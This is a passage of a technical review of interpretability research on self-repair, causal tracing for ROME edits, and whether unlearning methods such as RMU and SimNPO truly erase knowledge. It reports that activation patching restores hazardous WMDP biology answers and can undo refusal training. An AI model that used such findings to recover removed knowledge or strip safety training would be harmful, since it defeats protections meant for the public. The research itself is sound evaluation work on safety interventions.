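For one neuron in Qwen, the neuron's own contribution is about −1.79 and the gain is −1.16. The line gives −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core's signal gone and −0.63 with the signal reversed. A researcher who compared the first two states would record 1.16 logits of self-repair, even though the neuron works against the right verdict at every dose in the range and only does so less strongly when the core is weaker.

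### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and similar directions, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Sixty-eight of them (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a gain reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had gains near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Choosing them by vocabulary may have affected the ratio of counterweights to relays. The count of 68 shows only that these contributions depend on the core, because the researchers did not test whether the dependence is linear.

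In a separate test, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then ran doses of ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance in the new results, depending on the model, and the median error was 9 per cent of a neuron's range. This is good evidence of a gradual response, but the new doses lay between the old ones. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new results better than the fitted lines did, so the response has a slight curve. Past a dose of −1, the response levels off in most cases and the law no longer holds.

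The weights provide independent evidence that the connection exists before anyone disables anything. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction in which the core writes matches the direction that each later neuron reads. This measure ranked the neurons by the size of their gain fairly well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, without running the model. But it predicts the size of a neuron's ordinary contribution about equally well, so it doesn't isolate the gain.

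They also checked whether normalisation could explain the response, and it accounted for at most 4.5 per cent in the neurons they examined. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30 per cent could still be correct, because it comes from deleting a head's usual output, which shrinks the residual stream. Swapping in the partner's activation does not necessarily shrink it.

Even a carefully measured gain depends on which other components the researcher freezes. In GPT-2 small's name-finding circuit, seven of the ten heads after the core followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was a copy-suppression head, with a gain of −0.89. Another head responded nonlinearly until the researchers froze the copy-suppression head as well. Its response then became linear, and its gain nearly quadrupled.

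All the main results come from one kind of question and a single answer token. Nobody has yet shown that the law holds for long answers, where most safety interventions have to work.

### Repair or a standing opposition released

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is an illusion. In their view, the later components always counteract the core, and disabling the core merely removes that counteracting effect. Several earlier results fit this account, including the MLPs that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23 and the subtracting neurons that Rushing and Nanda described. In Gupta and colleagues' smallest model, the two copy-suppression heads supplied 0.58 of the 0.86 logits of repair.

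Other results fit the opposition account less well. In the 1B model, the same kind of head supplied nothing (−0.05 logits), while other attention heads supplied 1.11. In GPT-2 small, the eight backup name movers already supported the right name before Gong and colleagues disabled anything, and afterwards they supported it about three times as strongly. Such a head can still have a negative gain, since the gain only describes how its contribution changes with the core. But it's odd to describe extra support for the right name as the end of an opposition. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names in other kinds of text, and start doing so here when they receive the input the name movers normally read. They could copy names all along, so they are neither a reserve used only when other heads fail nor a source of opposition to the right name.

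So both things probably happen, in proportions that vary with the model and the task. The straight-line law shows that the response is gradual, but a backup can take over gradually too.

An evaluator cannot settle the question from the natural effects either. In two invented models, a main component adds 1.0 to the margin. In the first, a later component subtracts 0.7 only while the main one is active, and the rest of the model adds 2.0. In the second, the later component adds 0.7 only while the main one is inactive, and the rest of the model adds 1.3.

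| State | Margin with released opposition | Margin with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Main component disabled | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Main component disabled, later component frozen at its original value | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Main component active, later component at the value it takes after the disabling | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Main component disabled, later component set to contribute nothing | 2.0 | 1.3 |

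The first four rows give the four outcomes that determine all the natural effects. These outcomes are the same for both models, so both have a total effect of −0.3, a natural direct effect of −1.0 and indirect effects of +0.7. The models differ only in the last row, where the later component is held at a chosen value.

### What this means for disabling a component

If the later component is a backup, part of the remaining capability runs through it, and disabling it too will lower the score further. In GPT-2 small, disabling the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Finding the backups is difficult. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if a researcher tests only the intact model. Their method disables the main heads first, then ranks every other head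 by how much its effect has grown. It ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

If the later component was opposing the answer, disabling it too does not help and may make matters worse. The neuron in Qwen still lowers the margin for the right verdict after the core's signal is gone, so removing its influence would raise that margin. If the answer were dangerous, the developers would have disabled something that was suppressing it. The remaining capability comes from parts of the model that supported the answer from the start, so the developers would have to look for those instead.

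The choice between the two readings affects what developers should do next, but not how well the current model performs. Both invented models still have a margin of 2.0 after the main component is removed.

Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. When Gupta and colleagues used a better scheme to round the weights of retrieval heads, 55 per cent of the lost contribution reached the output in the 410M model and 91 per cent in the 12B model. If this holds beyond the retrieval of names, a developer who tests an edit on a small model will see more compensation than in a large one, and may reject the edit even though it would have worked on the large model.

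## Does a large mediated effect show where to edit?

To change a fact in a model, a developer has to choose which weights to alter. Several editing and unlearning methods choose layers by looking for components whose activations carry the fact to the output. But a large indirect effect doesn't guarantee a successful edit, because it describes activations on particular prompts, while an edit changes weights.

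### How ROME chose its layer

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

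ROME puts this idea to the test by rewriting one weight matrix, W, in one of those MLPs. If k\* is the key, the recorded activation for "Space Needle", and v\* is the output that makes the model answer "Paris", the new matrix is:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small unless k resembles k\*.

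To check their choice of layer, they repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects. They then tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of false statements to insert into a model. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on 100 per cent of the edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did equally well on the edited prompts, but the model then preferred the right answer for related subjects only 40.4 per cent of the time.

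Meng and colleagues took the match between tracing and editing as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But they compared averages over many facts, which cannot show whether tracing a particular fact helps in choosing which layer to edit for that fact. They also conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, the choice among those layers should hardly matter.

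### Does tracing predict which edits succeed?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, then used ROME to edit it separately at nine different layers. They put both results on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

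Tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(clean) − p(noisy))

Edit success = (q(after) − q(before)) / (1 − q(before))

If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer would be easier to rewrite there. In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewriting success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained:

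| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once Hase and colleagues knew the layer, tracing explained another 0.1 percentage points of the variance in editing success. However, ROME's average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. Much of the variance is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. Still, they got similar results when they scored paraphrases and related subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset or another way of locating facts.

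The experiments also covered tasks other than inserting a false fact, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained in editing success. It helped most with an artificial task that, like tracing, began with a noisy subject and aimed to restore the right answer. The relationship was also weak for erasing a fact, the task closest to unlearning.

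*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) challenges the same assumption for unlearning. In its controlled experiments, effective unlearning did not depend on changing one particular set of parameters.

### Why an edit can work in another layer

Causal tracing only moves a component between the values it takes on the clean prompt (t = 0) and the noisy one (t = 1). An edit instead makes the component produce a new value, m\*, and its effect on the clean prompt is:

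Y(0, m\*) − Y(0, M(0))

The editing method searches for an m\* that changes the answer, and this value can be far from anything the component produced before. So editing a component that contributed nothing to the old answer may still produce a new one.

Suppose an MLP in layer 6 adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and nothing else in the model favours either Seattle or Paris. An MLP in layer 9 has no indirect effect on the choice between them. A developer edits layer 9 so that it adds 10 to "Paris", and the model now prefers Paris by 6. This edit scores 100 per cent on the edited question, but layer 6 still adds 4 to "Seattle", so the old answer returns if someone cancels what layer 9 writes. Editing layer 6 to add 10 to "Paris" and nothing to "Seattle" would get the same score and also remove the old contribution.

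Hase and colleagues propose this kind of override as an explanation. They suggest that an edit to one layer can outweigh information the model has gathered over five or ten others, but they leave testing this hypothesis to later work. If it is right, tracing may still matter for what remains in the model after an edit, which their measure of success was not designed to detect.

### Looking up a fact and reading it out

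In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested what information remains in a model after an edit. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in fairly early layers add information about the athlete's sport to the residual stream, a stage they call fact lookup. Later heads and MLPs extract that information and turn it into an answer. A method that ranks components by their effect on the output may favour the extraction stage, and an edit there would leave the information about the sport in the residual stream for other components to use.

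They compared the two approaches in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They ranked components by their effect on the output using causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. They looked for the lookup stage for 1,567 athletes by training probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from a layer's activations. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 or 8, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. They then fine-tuned only the selected components, keeping the number of trainable weights equal across selections.

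Most versions did about equally well on questions worded as in training, but the versions differed greatly on other wordings. The table shows the results when Guo and colleagues tried to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. Lower is better in the two middle columns.

| Weights trained | Basketball, original wording | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
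| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport when prompted with the original wording, but still picked it in 76.7 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs gave the best multiple-choice result, although training the whole model came fairly close. The random selection barely worked, but Guo and colleagues had not tuned its training settings separately.

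In a related experiment, models were edited to replace the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones, then retrained on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested on the other half. Models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of the lost accuracy, and models edited in the lookup MLPs about 20 per cent. The lookup edit had a much smaller advantage over the baselines, since training the whole model, all MLPs or a random selection gave competitive results. The same test on CounterFact was uninformative because no version recovered more than 7 per cent.

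Guo and colleagues also trained probes on unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes still identified the original sport in early layers with almost perfect accuracy. They identified it least often after lookup edits. This comparison somewhat favours the lookup edits, because the researchers had used similar probes to choose the layers for those edits.

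They could not use probes to choose the lookup layers for CounterFact because its answers do not fall into a few categories. Instead they used path patching, first to find components that write the answer directly to the logits, then to find the MLPs that act through those components. So they also chose these layers by a mediated effect, but one along a particular path. For CounterFact, the components that attribution patching selected covered 60 per cent of the extraction MLPs' weights and only 9 per cent of the lookup MLPs' weights. Those that causal tracing selected covered 30 and 36 per cent respectively.

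These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Editing works at many locations if success only means that the model gives the new answer. Results differ more between locations when researchers ask for the fact in another form or look for traces of it inside the model.

### Choosing where to unlearn

Some developers still use tracing to choose layers for unlearning. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes Agrawal and Huang's entry in a competition to remove invented documents and personal details from two OLMo models. They traced 125 questions about details such as email addresses and found the largest effects in layers 0 to 5. The method may partly explain this result, because it adds noise to the word embeddings, and restoring the states just above them removes some of that noise before it spreads. Agrawal and Huang then trained only these six layers, aiming to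 make the model's answers worse on the forget set while preserving its answers on the rest.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, this did less damage than training every layer, scoring 0.946 on retained questions compared with 0.341. But training every layer also removed more of the forget set. The competition entry for the 1-billion-parameter model came second. Agrawal and Huang compared the chosen layers only with the whole model, not with six other layers, so the benefit may come from training fewer weights. The final 7-billion-parameter entry also lost general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 50.9 to 27.5 per cent, where guessing gives 25.

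A single choice of layers may also be wrong for many facts. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states from a model trained on facts about invented authors into a retain-only model. The retain-only model predicted 61 per cent of the answer tokens by itself and 100 per cent with the copied states. This is expected at the last layer, where the copied state already contains a nearly finished answer. The earliest layer from which copying reliably worked is more useful to know, and it varied widely from token to token.

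TULIP estimates the layer where the answer is complete, separately for each token, and trains the model to remove the answer there. Kim and colleagues scored it by how hard it was for a statistical test to distinguish the unlearned model from one trained only on the data to be retained. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best competing method. In another test, on a 3-billion-parameter model, TULIP scored 0.16, compared with 0.37 for a method with a fixed layer. Kim and colleagues also report that choosing the layer for each input improved existing unlearning methods. This doesn't contradict the weak results for causal tracing, because TULIP looks for the layer where the answer is complete, not the component with the largest indirect effect.

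Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, leave the original weights unchanged and add small networks that multiply selected neurons in the last few layers by numbers between 0 and 1. The multipliers average between 0.01 and 0.06 on text about the forgotten topic, which almost switches the neurons off, and around 0.8 on other text. Prenkaj and colleagues choose the neurons whose activations vary most across the forget set. Despite the method's name, they do not choose them by measuring causal effects.

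A method that alters only selected neurons has been called causal because every change in behaviour must come through them. Restoring their original activations, M(0), gives back the original model, so the natural direct effect is zero and the whole effect is indirect. But this would be equally true if the method had selected irrelevant neurons. It is also true of ROME, since restoring the edited MLP's output undoes the edit. That an intervention acts entirely through the part developers altered is therefore no evidence that the knowledge was stored there.

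The method performed well on prompts designed to draw out the forgotten knowledge, scoring 0.052 for recall, compared with 0.250 for the strongest competitor. However, the knowledge is only suppressed, because anyone with access to the weights can delete the added networks and recover the original model. Prenkaj and colleagues conclude instead that the knowledge is gone.

### Why some facts are harder to unlearn

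Mediated effects may be more useful for predicting which facts will resist unlearning. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, mapped the connections inside a model that contribute most to each answer, using an approximation of each connection's indirect effect. They identified groups of facts that were especially easy or hard to unlearn, and mapped the connections for each group. For any other fact, they calculated:

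Difficulty = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

Here s_E is the similarity of the fact's map to the easy group's map, and s_H is its similarity to the hard group's map. A score near 0 predicts that the fact will be easy to remove, and a score near 1 predicts that it will be hard.

They then unlearned sets of facts with high or low scores, using the same methods and settings. Averaged over four methods, unlearning scored 57.8 points on the standard set, 43.7 on the hard set and 61.1 on the easy one. Unlearning the hard set also did slightly more damage to other knowledge. The hard facts depended more on connections among later MLPs and from those MLPs to the output, while the easy facts depended more on connections among early and middle MLPs.

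The score does not come from the model's internals alone, because Cheng and colleagues had to run unlearning to find the easy and hard groups. It also does not show that late connections cause the difficulty. Testing that would require either changing where a model processes a fact while keeping the fact the same, or directing the unlearning at those connections. Cheng and colleagues suggest the second test as future work.

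*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the way a model organises its knowledge matters. Its experiment kept the data and the three unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. With all three methods, models in which the forget set was more separate from other knowledge lost less of that other knowledge.

### Effects on unrelated prompts

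Tracing a fact uses only prompts about that fact, so it gives no information about what else an edit will change. ROME's formula gives a reason to expect other changes, because the edited matrix produces a different output for every key k where (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk is not zero, though the difference is usually small.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built an audit to find such changes. The original and altered models answer the same prompts. A language model reads some of the answers and describes a possible difference between the two models. Another language model then uses this description to try to tell which of the two wrote a new answer, and a statistical test removes descriptions that may have worked by chance.

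The audit covered knowledge editing, unlearning and training on another model's reasoning. The prompts came from general collections about personality, common misconceptions and stereotypes. On the personality prompts, an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences passed the test for the edited model, compared with 108 for the model trained on reasoning. On the stereotype prompts, 37 of 50 passed for the edited model and 25 for the model trained on reasoning.

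Most of the differences were slight. On the personality prompts, the descriptions that passed scored an average of 0.63 at telling the two models apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average fell to 0.57 on other groups of prompts from the same collection. Pope and colleagues measured total effects on behaviour, so their results do not show which components produced the changes. But a developer who checked only the traced fact and its paraphrases would have missed these changes.

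### What localisation can support

Precise localisation can help if it identifies the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models on personal details of six groups of invented people. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly scattered 5 per cent of the eligible weights. This let the researchers check whether each unlearning method, applied to three of the groups, had changed the right weights.

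Existing methods did little better than chance at finding the right weights. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation to those weights and 1 means a perfect match, a leading method scored 0.515 in the smaller model. A simple method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. The simple method removed email addresses at least as well as the others and damaged other knowledge less, and the models it edited leaked the fewest addresses after further training. For phone and driving licence numbers, the leading method limited such leaks equally well.

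Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing on these models, though one method they tested chooses its layers using earlier tracing results. Tracing whole layers could not have found the right weights, because they were scattered across almost the entire network. Ordinary training may not confine a fact to any small set of weights. Further training can also change which components matter, a problem that *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) raises for methods that locate components only in the original model.

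A large indirect effect is evidence that a component of the original model carries information the answer depends on for the prompts tested. That is a good reason to try an edit there. To show that the location made the edit better, developers have to compare the edit with equally large ones elsewhere, using tests that can distinguish a fact the model has lost from one the edit has overridden.

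## Did unlearning erase the knowledge or block its use?

When an unlearned model stops answering a question, it may have lost the fact or only stopped using it. To find out which, researchers patch activations between the original model and the unlearned one while running both on the same text. The treatment is therefore the unlearning instead of a changed prompt.

### Patching in two directions

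Let t be 0 for the original model and 1 for the unlearned one, and let the mediator M be the residual stream after some layer. Patching the original model's activations into the unlearned model at that layer gives the score Y(1, M(0)), which we can use to calculate the natural direct and total natural indirect effects. If the score returns to its original level, the direct effect is zero, so any weights that unlearning changed after that layer do not lower the score when they receive the original activations.

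Running the original model with the unlearned model's activations gives Y(0, M(1)), which is used to calculate the pure natural indirect effect. If the original model still answers correctly, those activations are enough for its later layers to produce the answer. If it fails, the activations either lack the necessary information or encode it in a form those layers can't use.

When researchers replace the residual stream at every token, the hybrid consists of the donor's layers up to the patch followed by the recipient's remaining layers. Some results are therefore certain in advance. If the patch comes before the first layer that unlearning changed, the two models' activations are identical there, so both indirect effects are zero. If it comes after the last changed layer, the remaining layers are identical in both models, so the original model's activations restore its answers exactly.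 That recovery would occur whether or not the knowledge survived. Only patches between the first and last changed layers are informative.

### How RMU, ELM and SimNPO work

In the later version of their paper, Li and colleagues replaced CUT with a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Lee and colleagues give its training loss as:

Loss = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retained text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

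Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the original model's activation there. The vector u is a random direction, fixed throughout training, and c sets how far to push along it. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless target, and the second, weighted by α, keeps activations on other text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The loss has no term for the answers to hazardous questions or for what the later layers store.

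SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, works on the output instead. For an answer y to a question x in the forget set, let s be how unexpected the model finds the answer, averaged over its |y| tokens:

s = −(1/|y|) × log p(y | x)

Loss = −(2γ/β) × average over the forget set of log σ(β(s − δ)) + α × ordinary training loss on retained text

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the settings γ, β, δ and α. Training raises s, which makes the answer less likely, but raises it less strongly once s is well above δ. Unlike RMU, SimNPO can change every layer.

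ELM is a method for erasing a whole concept. The version of Zephyr unlearned with ELM differs from the original only in blocks 5 to 8. Each block consists of one layer's attention heads and MLP.

### Restoring coefficients and value vectors

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, restored different parts of unlearned models separately. Each MLP neuron stores a value vector in its weights, and a coefficient that depends on the text determines how much of that vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. Unlearning could damage the value vectors, change their coefficients, or change the attention heads' outputs.

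Hong and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, choosing ten well-known concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter. They unlearned these with two methods based on fine-tuning. They then restored one kind of part at a time, in five neighbouring layers, and compared the logits with those of the original model:

Recovery = 1 − (squared distance from the original logits after restoring) / (squared distance before restoring)

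A score of 1 means the logits match the original model's, and 0 means no improvement. Restoring the value vectors never raised the score above 0.001. Restoring the attention outputs in the later layers raised it above 0.3, and restoring the MLP coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. Restoring the attention outputs and coefficients together raised it to a peak above 0.9.

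In those runs, the outputs of the layers after the restored part could change, so restoring attention may have worked by changing later coefficients. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the other parts frozen at their unlearned values. Restoring attention then recovered only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the coefficients of the last three layers still recovered 0.8 or more. Most of attention's contribution in the earlier runs came from its effect on the coefficients of later MLPs.

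Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods leave the stored knowledge intact and change how the model retrieves it. Restoring the original value vectors had almost no effect, but this is weak support, because a value vector contributes only in proportion to its coefficient. If the unlearned model no longer uses a vector, restoring it changes little, whether or not training had damaged it. Better evidence comes from restoring the original coefficients, which recovered most of the original output with the unlearned model's value vectors, so those vectors must still have been usable. But Hong and colleagues recorded these coefficients in the original model's last layers, where its reply was almost fully computed, so the coefficients may themselves have contained the answer.

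### Restoring features in image classifiers

The same difficulty appears in a study of image classifiers. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on a vision transformer that had learned to sort pictures into ten classes. Each method had to make the network forget one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that respond to that class in the original network, and then changed the same features in the unlearned one:

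restored value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

On one standard image dataset, networks from eight of the 12 methods recognised more than 80 per cent of the forgotten images after this change in at least one of three layers. Jang and colleagues describe such methods as suppression.

Because of the factor of 10, the experiment doesn't measure a natural effect. If a feature has the value 2 for a picture in the original network and 0 in the unlearned one, the restored value is 20, which neither network produces for that picture. A factor of 1 would have given Y(1, M(0)).

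One of the 12 methods was to retrain the pretrained network without the forgotten class, which is usually the standard for judging other methods. This network recognised none of the forgotten birds, but with the restored features it recognised between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent of them. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge of images from the first round of training, which retraining didn't remove. They may be right, since the network had seen millions of other pictures, but the amplified features may instead have supplied the answer. The test can't distinguish the two explanations, because it leads to the same conclusion about the reference network as about the suspect ones.

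Only a method that resets whole layers allowed no recovery, which Jang and colleagues count as deletion. It could also mean that the new layers never learned to use the restored features, in which case the earlier layers might still encode birds.

### Swapping the blocks that RMU changed

The most detailed measurements of unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models come from Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*. They patched the residual stream at every token between Zephyr and three unlearned versions of it. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the original model scored 65.0 per cent, the RMU version 30.3, the ELM version 24.2 and the SimNPO version 46.0.

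Patching in the original model's activations brought the RMU, ELM and SimNPO models back to nearly the original score. The RMU model reached 63.2 per cent accuracy when patched after block 6, even though the activations then passed through blocks 7 and 8, which RMU had also changed. ELM reached 62.5 per cent when patched after block 7, and SimNPO reached 65.4 per cent when patched after block 14. Accuracy on general questions from MMLU hardly changed.

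Sharma and Trivedi also exchanged single blocks between the original model and the RMU version. Because the two models differ in only three blocks, their results cover every combination:

| Blocks with RMU's weights | Accuracy on WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 65.0% |
| Any one of the three | 64–66% |
| 7 and 8 | 63% |
| 6 and 8 | 62% |
| 6 and 7 | 47% |
| 6, 7 and 8 (the RMU model) | 30.3% |

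Restoring a single original block in the RMU model recovers much of the lost accuracy, raising it to 63 per cent for block 6, 62 per cent for block 7 and 47 per cent for block 8. But inserting a single RMU block into the original model does not lower accuracy. It falls to 30 per cent only when all three are inserted.

The table contains the four outcomes of a mediation analysis. Take the residual stream after block 6 as the mediator:

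- Y(0, M(0)), the original model: 65.0
- Y(1, M(1)), the RMU model: 30.3
- Y(1, M(0)), the original block 6 followed by RMU's blocks 7 and 8: 63
- Y(0, M(1)), RMU's block 6 followed by the original blocks 7 and 8: about 65

The total effect of unlearning is −34.7 points. The natural direct effect is −2, the total natural indirect effect is about −33, and the pure natural indirect effect is about zero. So the interaction is about −33 points, nearly the whole effect. RMU's change to block 6 and its changes to blocks 7 and 8 do almost all their damage in combination, just as Pearl's patient recovered only with both the treatment and the aspirin.

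The two directions give more similar results when the mediator is moved one block later, to the activations after block 7. The original model's activations there fully restore the RMU model's score, to 65.8 per cent. RMU's activations lower the original model's score to 47 per cent, a pure indirect effect of −18 points. The interaction is now about half of the total effect.

An evaluator who ran only one kind of swap would misjudge where RMU acts. Restoring block 6 alone recovers 33 points, block 7 alone 32, and block 8 alone 17. These gains add up to 82 points, although the total loss was only 35. Inserting the blocks one at a time suggests that none of them matters. Neither set of results can be used to divide the effect among the blocks, because the effect depends on the blocks in combination.

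Perhaps each changed block moves the activations part of the way towards the random target, and the later layers still work when the shift is only partial. Sharma and Trivedi saw a similar threshold in a different test, on models trained to refuse harmful requests. As they gradually moved the activations from the trained model's values towards those of the model before safety training, refusals stayed as common as before until halfway, then declined steadily.

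### Why reversal is not localisation

Sharma and Trivedi argue that the depth at which a patch restores the old behaviour doesn't show where training made its change. A reversal after layer l could mean that training installed the new behaviour in the layers up to l. It could also mean that the new behaviour also needs the later layers, which can't produce it by themselves when they receive the old activations.

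To tell these apart, they ran the patch in the opposite direction, feeding the trained model's early blocks into the original model's late ones. If the change lies in the early blocks, this should produce the new behaviour. This patch measures the pure indirect effect, which shows whether making the early changes is enough to install the behaviour. The total indirect effect shows whether undoing those changes is enough to reverse it.

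The results differ between behaviours:

- In two of the three models reported, refusal of harmful requests passed both tests at about the same depth, so the early blocks seem to contain the change.
- Sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever view the user states, did not. Training had made the models less sycophantic, and patching in the old activations undid this within the first quarter of the layers in three models. But in two of those three, no number of trained blocks lowered the original model's sycophancy to the trained model's level.
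- Emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad medical advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, disappeared when the patch came by the middle layers. Installing it took most of the trained blocks.

For RMU and ELM, swapping blocks among the few that the methods altered changes the score, whether original blocks go into the unlearned model or unlearned blocks go into the original. Sharma and Trivedi therefore call these edits approximately localised, even though the changed blocks depend on one another. SimNPO's effect is spread more widely, and it takes more blocks to produce than to undo. Restoring eight neighbouring blocks raised SimNPO's accuracy to 62–64 per cent, while restoring the best single block raised it only to 55. Putting the most damaging set of eight SimNPO blocks into the original model lowered its accuracy only to 57 per cent, well above SimNPO's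 own 46.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, copying activations from the unlearned model into the original. Their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) measures how much of a fact the original model can still recover from those activations. Computing it requires the original model, the unlearned model and a retain-only model.

All three models receive the same question and correct answer, so none generates its own text. The outcome is the average log-probability of the tokens that state the fact. Lee and colleagues patch the residual stream only at the positions where the model predicts those tokens.

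In the first stage, the retain-only model is the donor. For each layer l:

Δ₁(l) = log-probability in the original model − log-probability with retain-only activations at layer l

A large Δ₁ means that the original model has information about the fact at this layer that the retain-only model lacks. Lee and colleagues keep only the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.

In the second stage, the unlearned model takes the retain-only model's place:

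Δ₂(l) = log-probability in the original model − log-probability with unlearned activations at layer l

Each of these is a pure natural indirect effect with the sign reversed. In the first stage the treatment is training without the fact, and in the second it is unlearning. The score compares them:

Erasure ratio at layer l = Δ₂(l) / Δ₁(l), limited to the range from 0 to 1

UDS = sum of Δ₁(l) × erasure ratio / sum of Δ₁(l)

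The score is 1 when activations from the unlearned model degrade the original model's performance as much as activations from a model that never learned the fact, and 0 when they don't degrade it at all. For a whole model, Lee and colleagues average the score over all facts.

They give an example in which the fact is that an invented author writes historical fiction. Developers had trained the model to prefer "I don't know" over the right answer. For every second layer, the losses were:

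| Layer | Δ₁ (retain-only donor) | Δ₂ (unlearned donor) | Erasure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

At layer 7, the unlearned activations made the right answer slightly more likely, so the ratio is set to 0. In the other rows, multiplying the ratio by Δ₁ simply gives Δ₂ again. For these five layers the score is therefore:

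(0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436) / (0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713) = 0.862 / 4.249 ≈ 0.20

Lee and colleagues report a score of 0.209 when the remaining layers are included. By this measure, about four fifths of the fact is still available to the original model.

The paper compares this with the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the model's final matrix to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the layers between. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 for the same fact. Unlearning had apparently moved the information into a form that the final matrix can't decode directly but that the intermediate layers can still process. Failing to decode information from a layer is therefore poor evidence that it has been erased.

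### How well the score works

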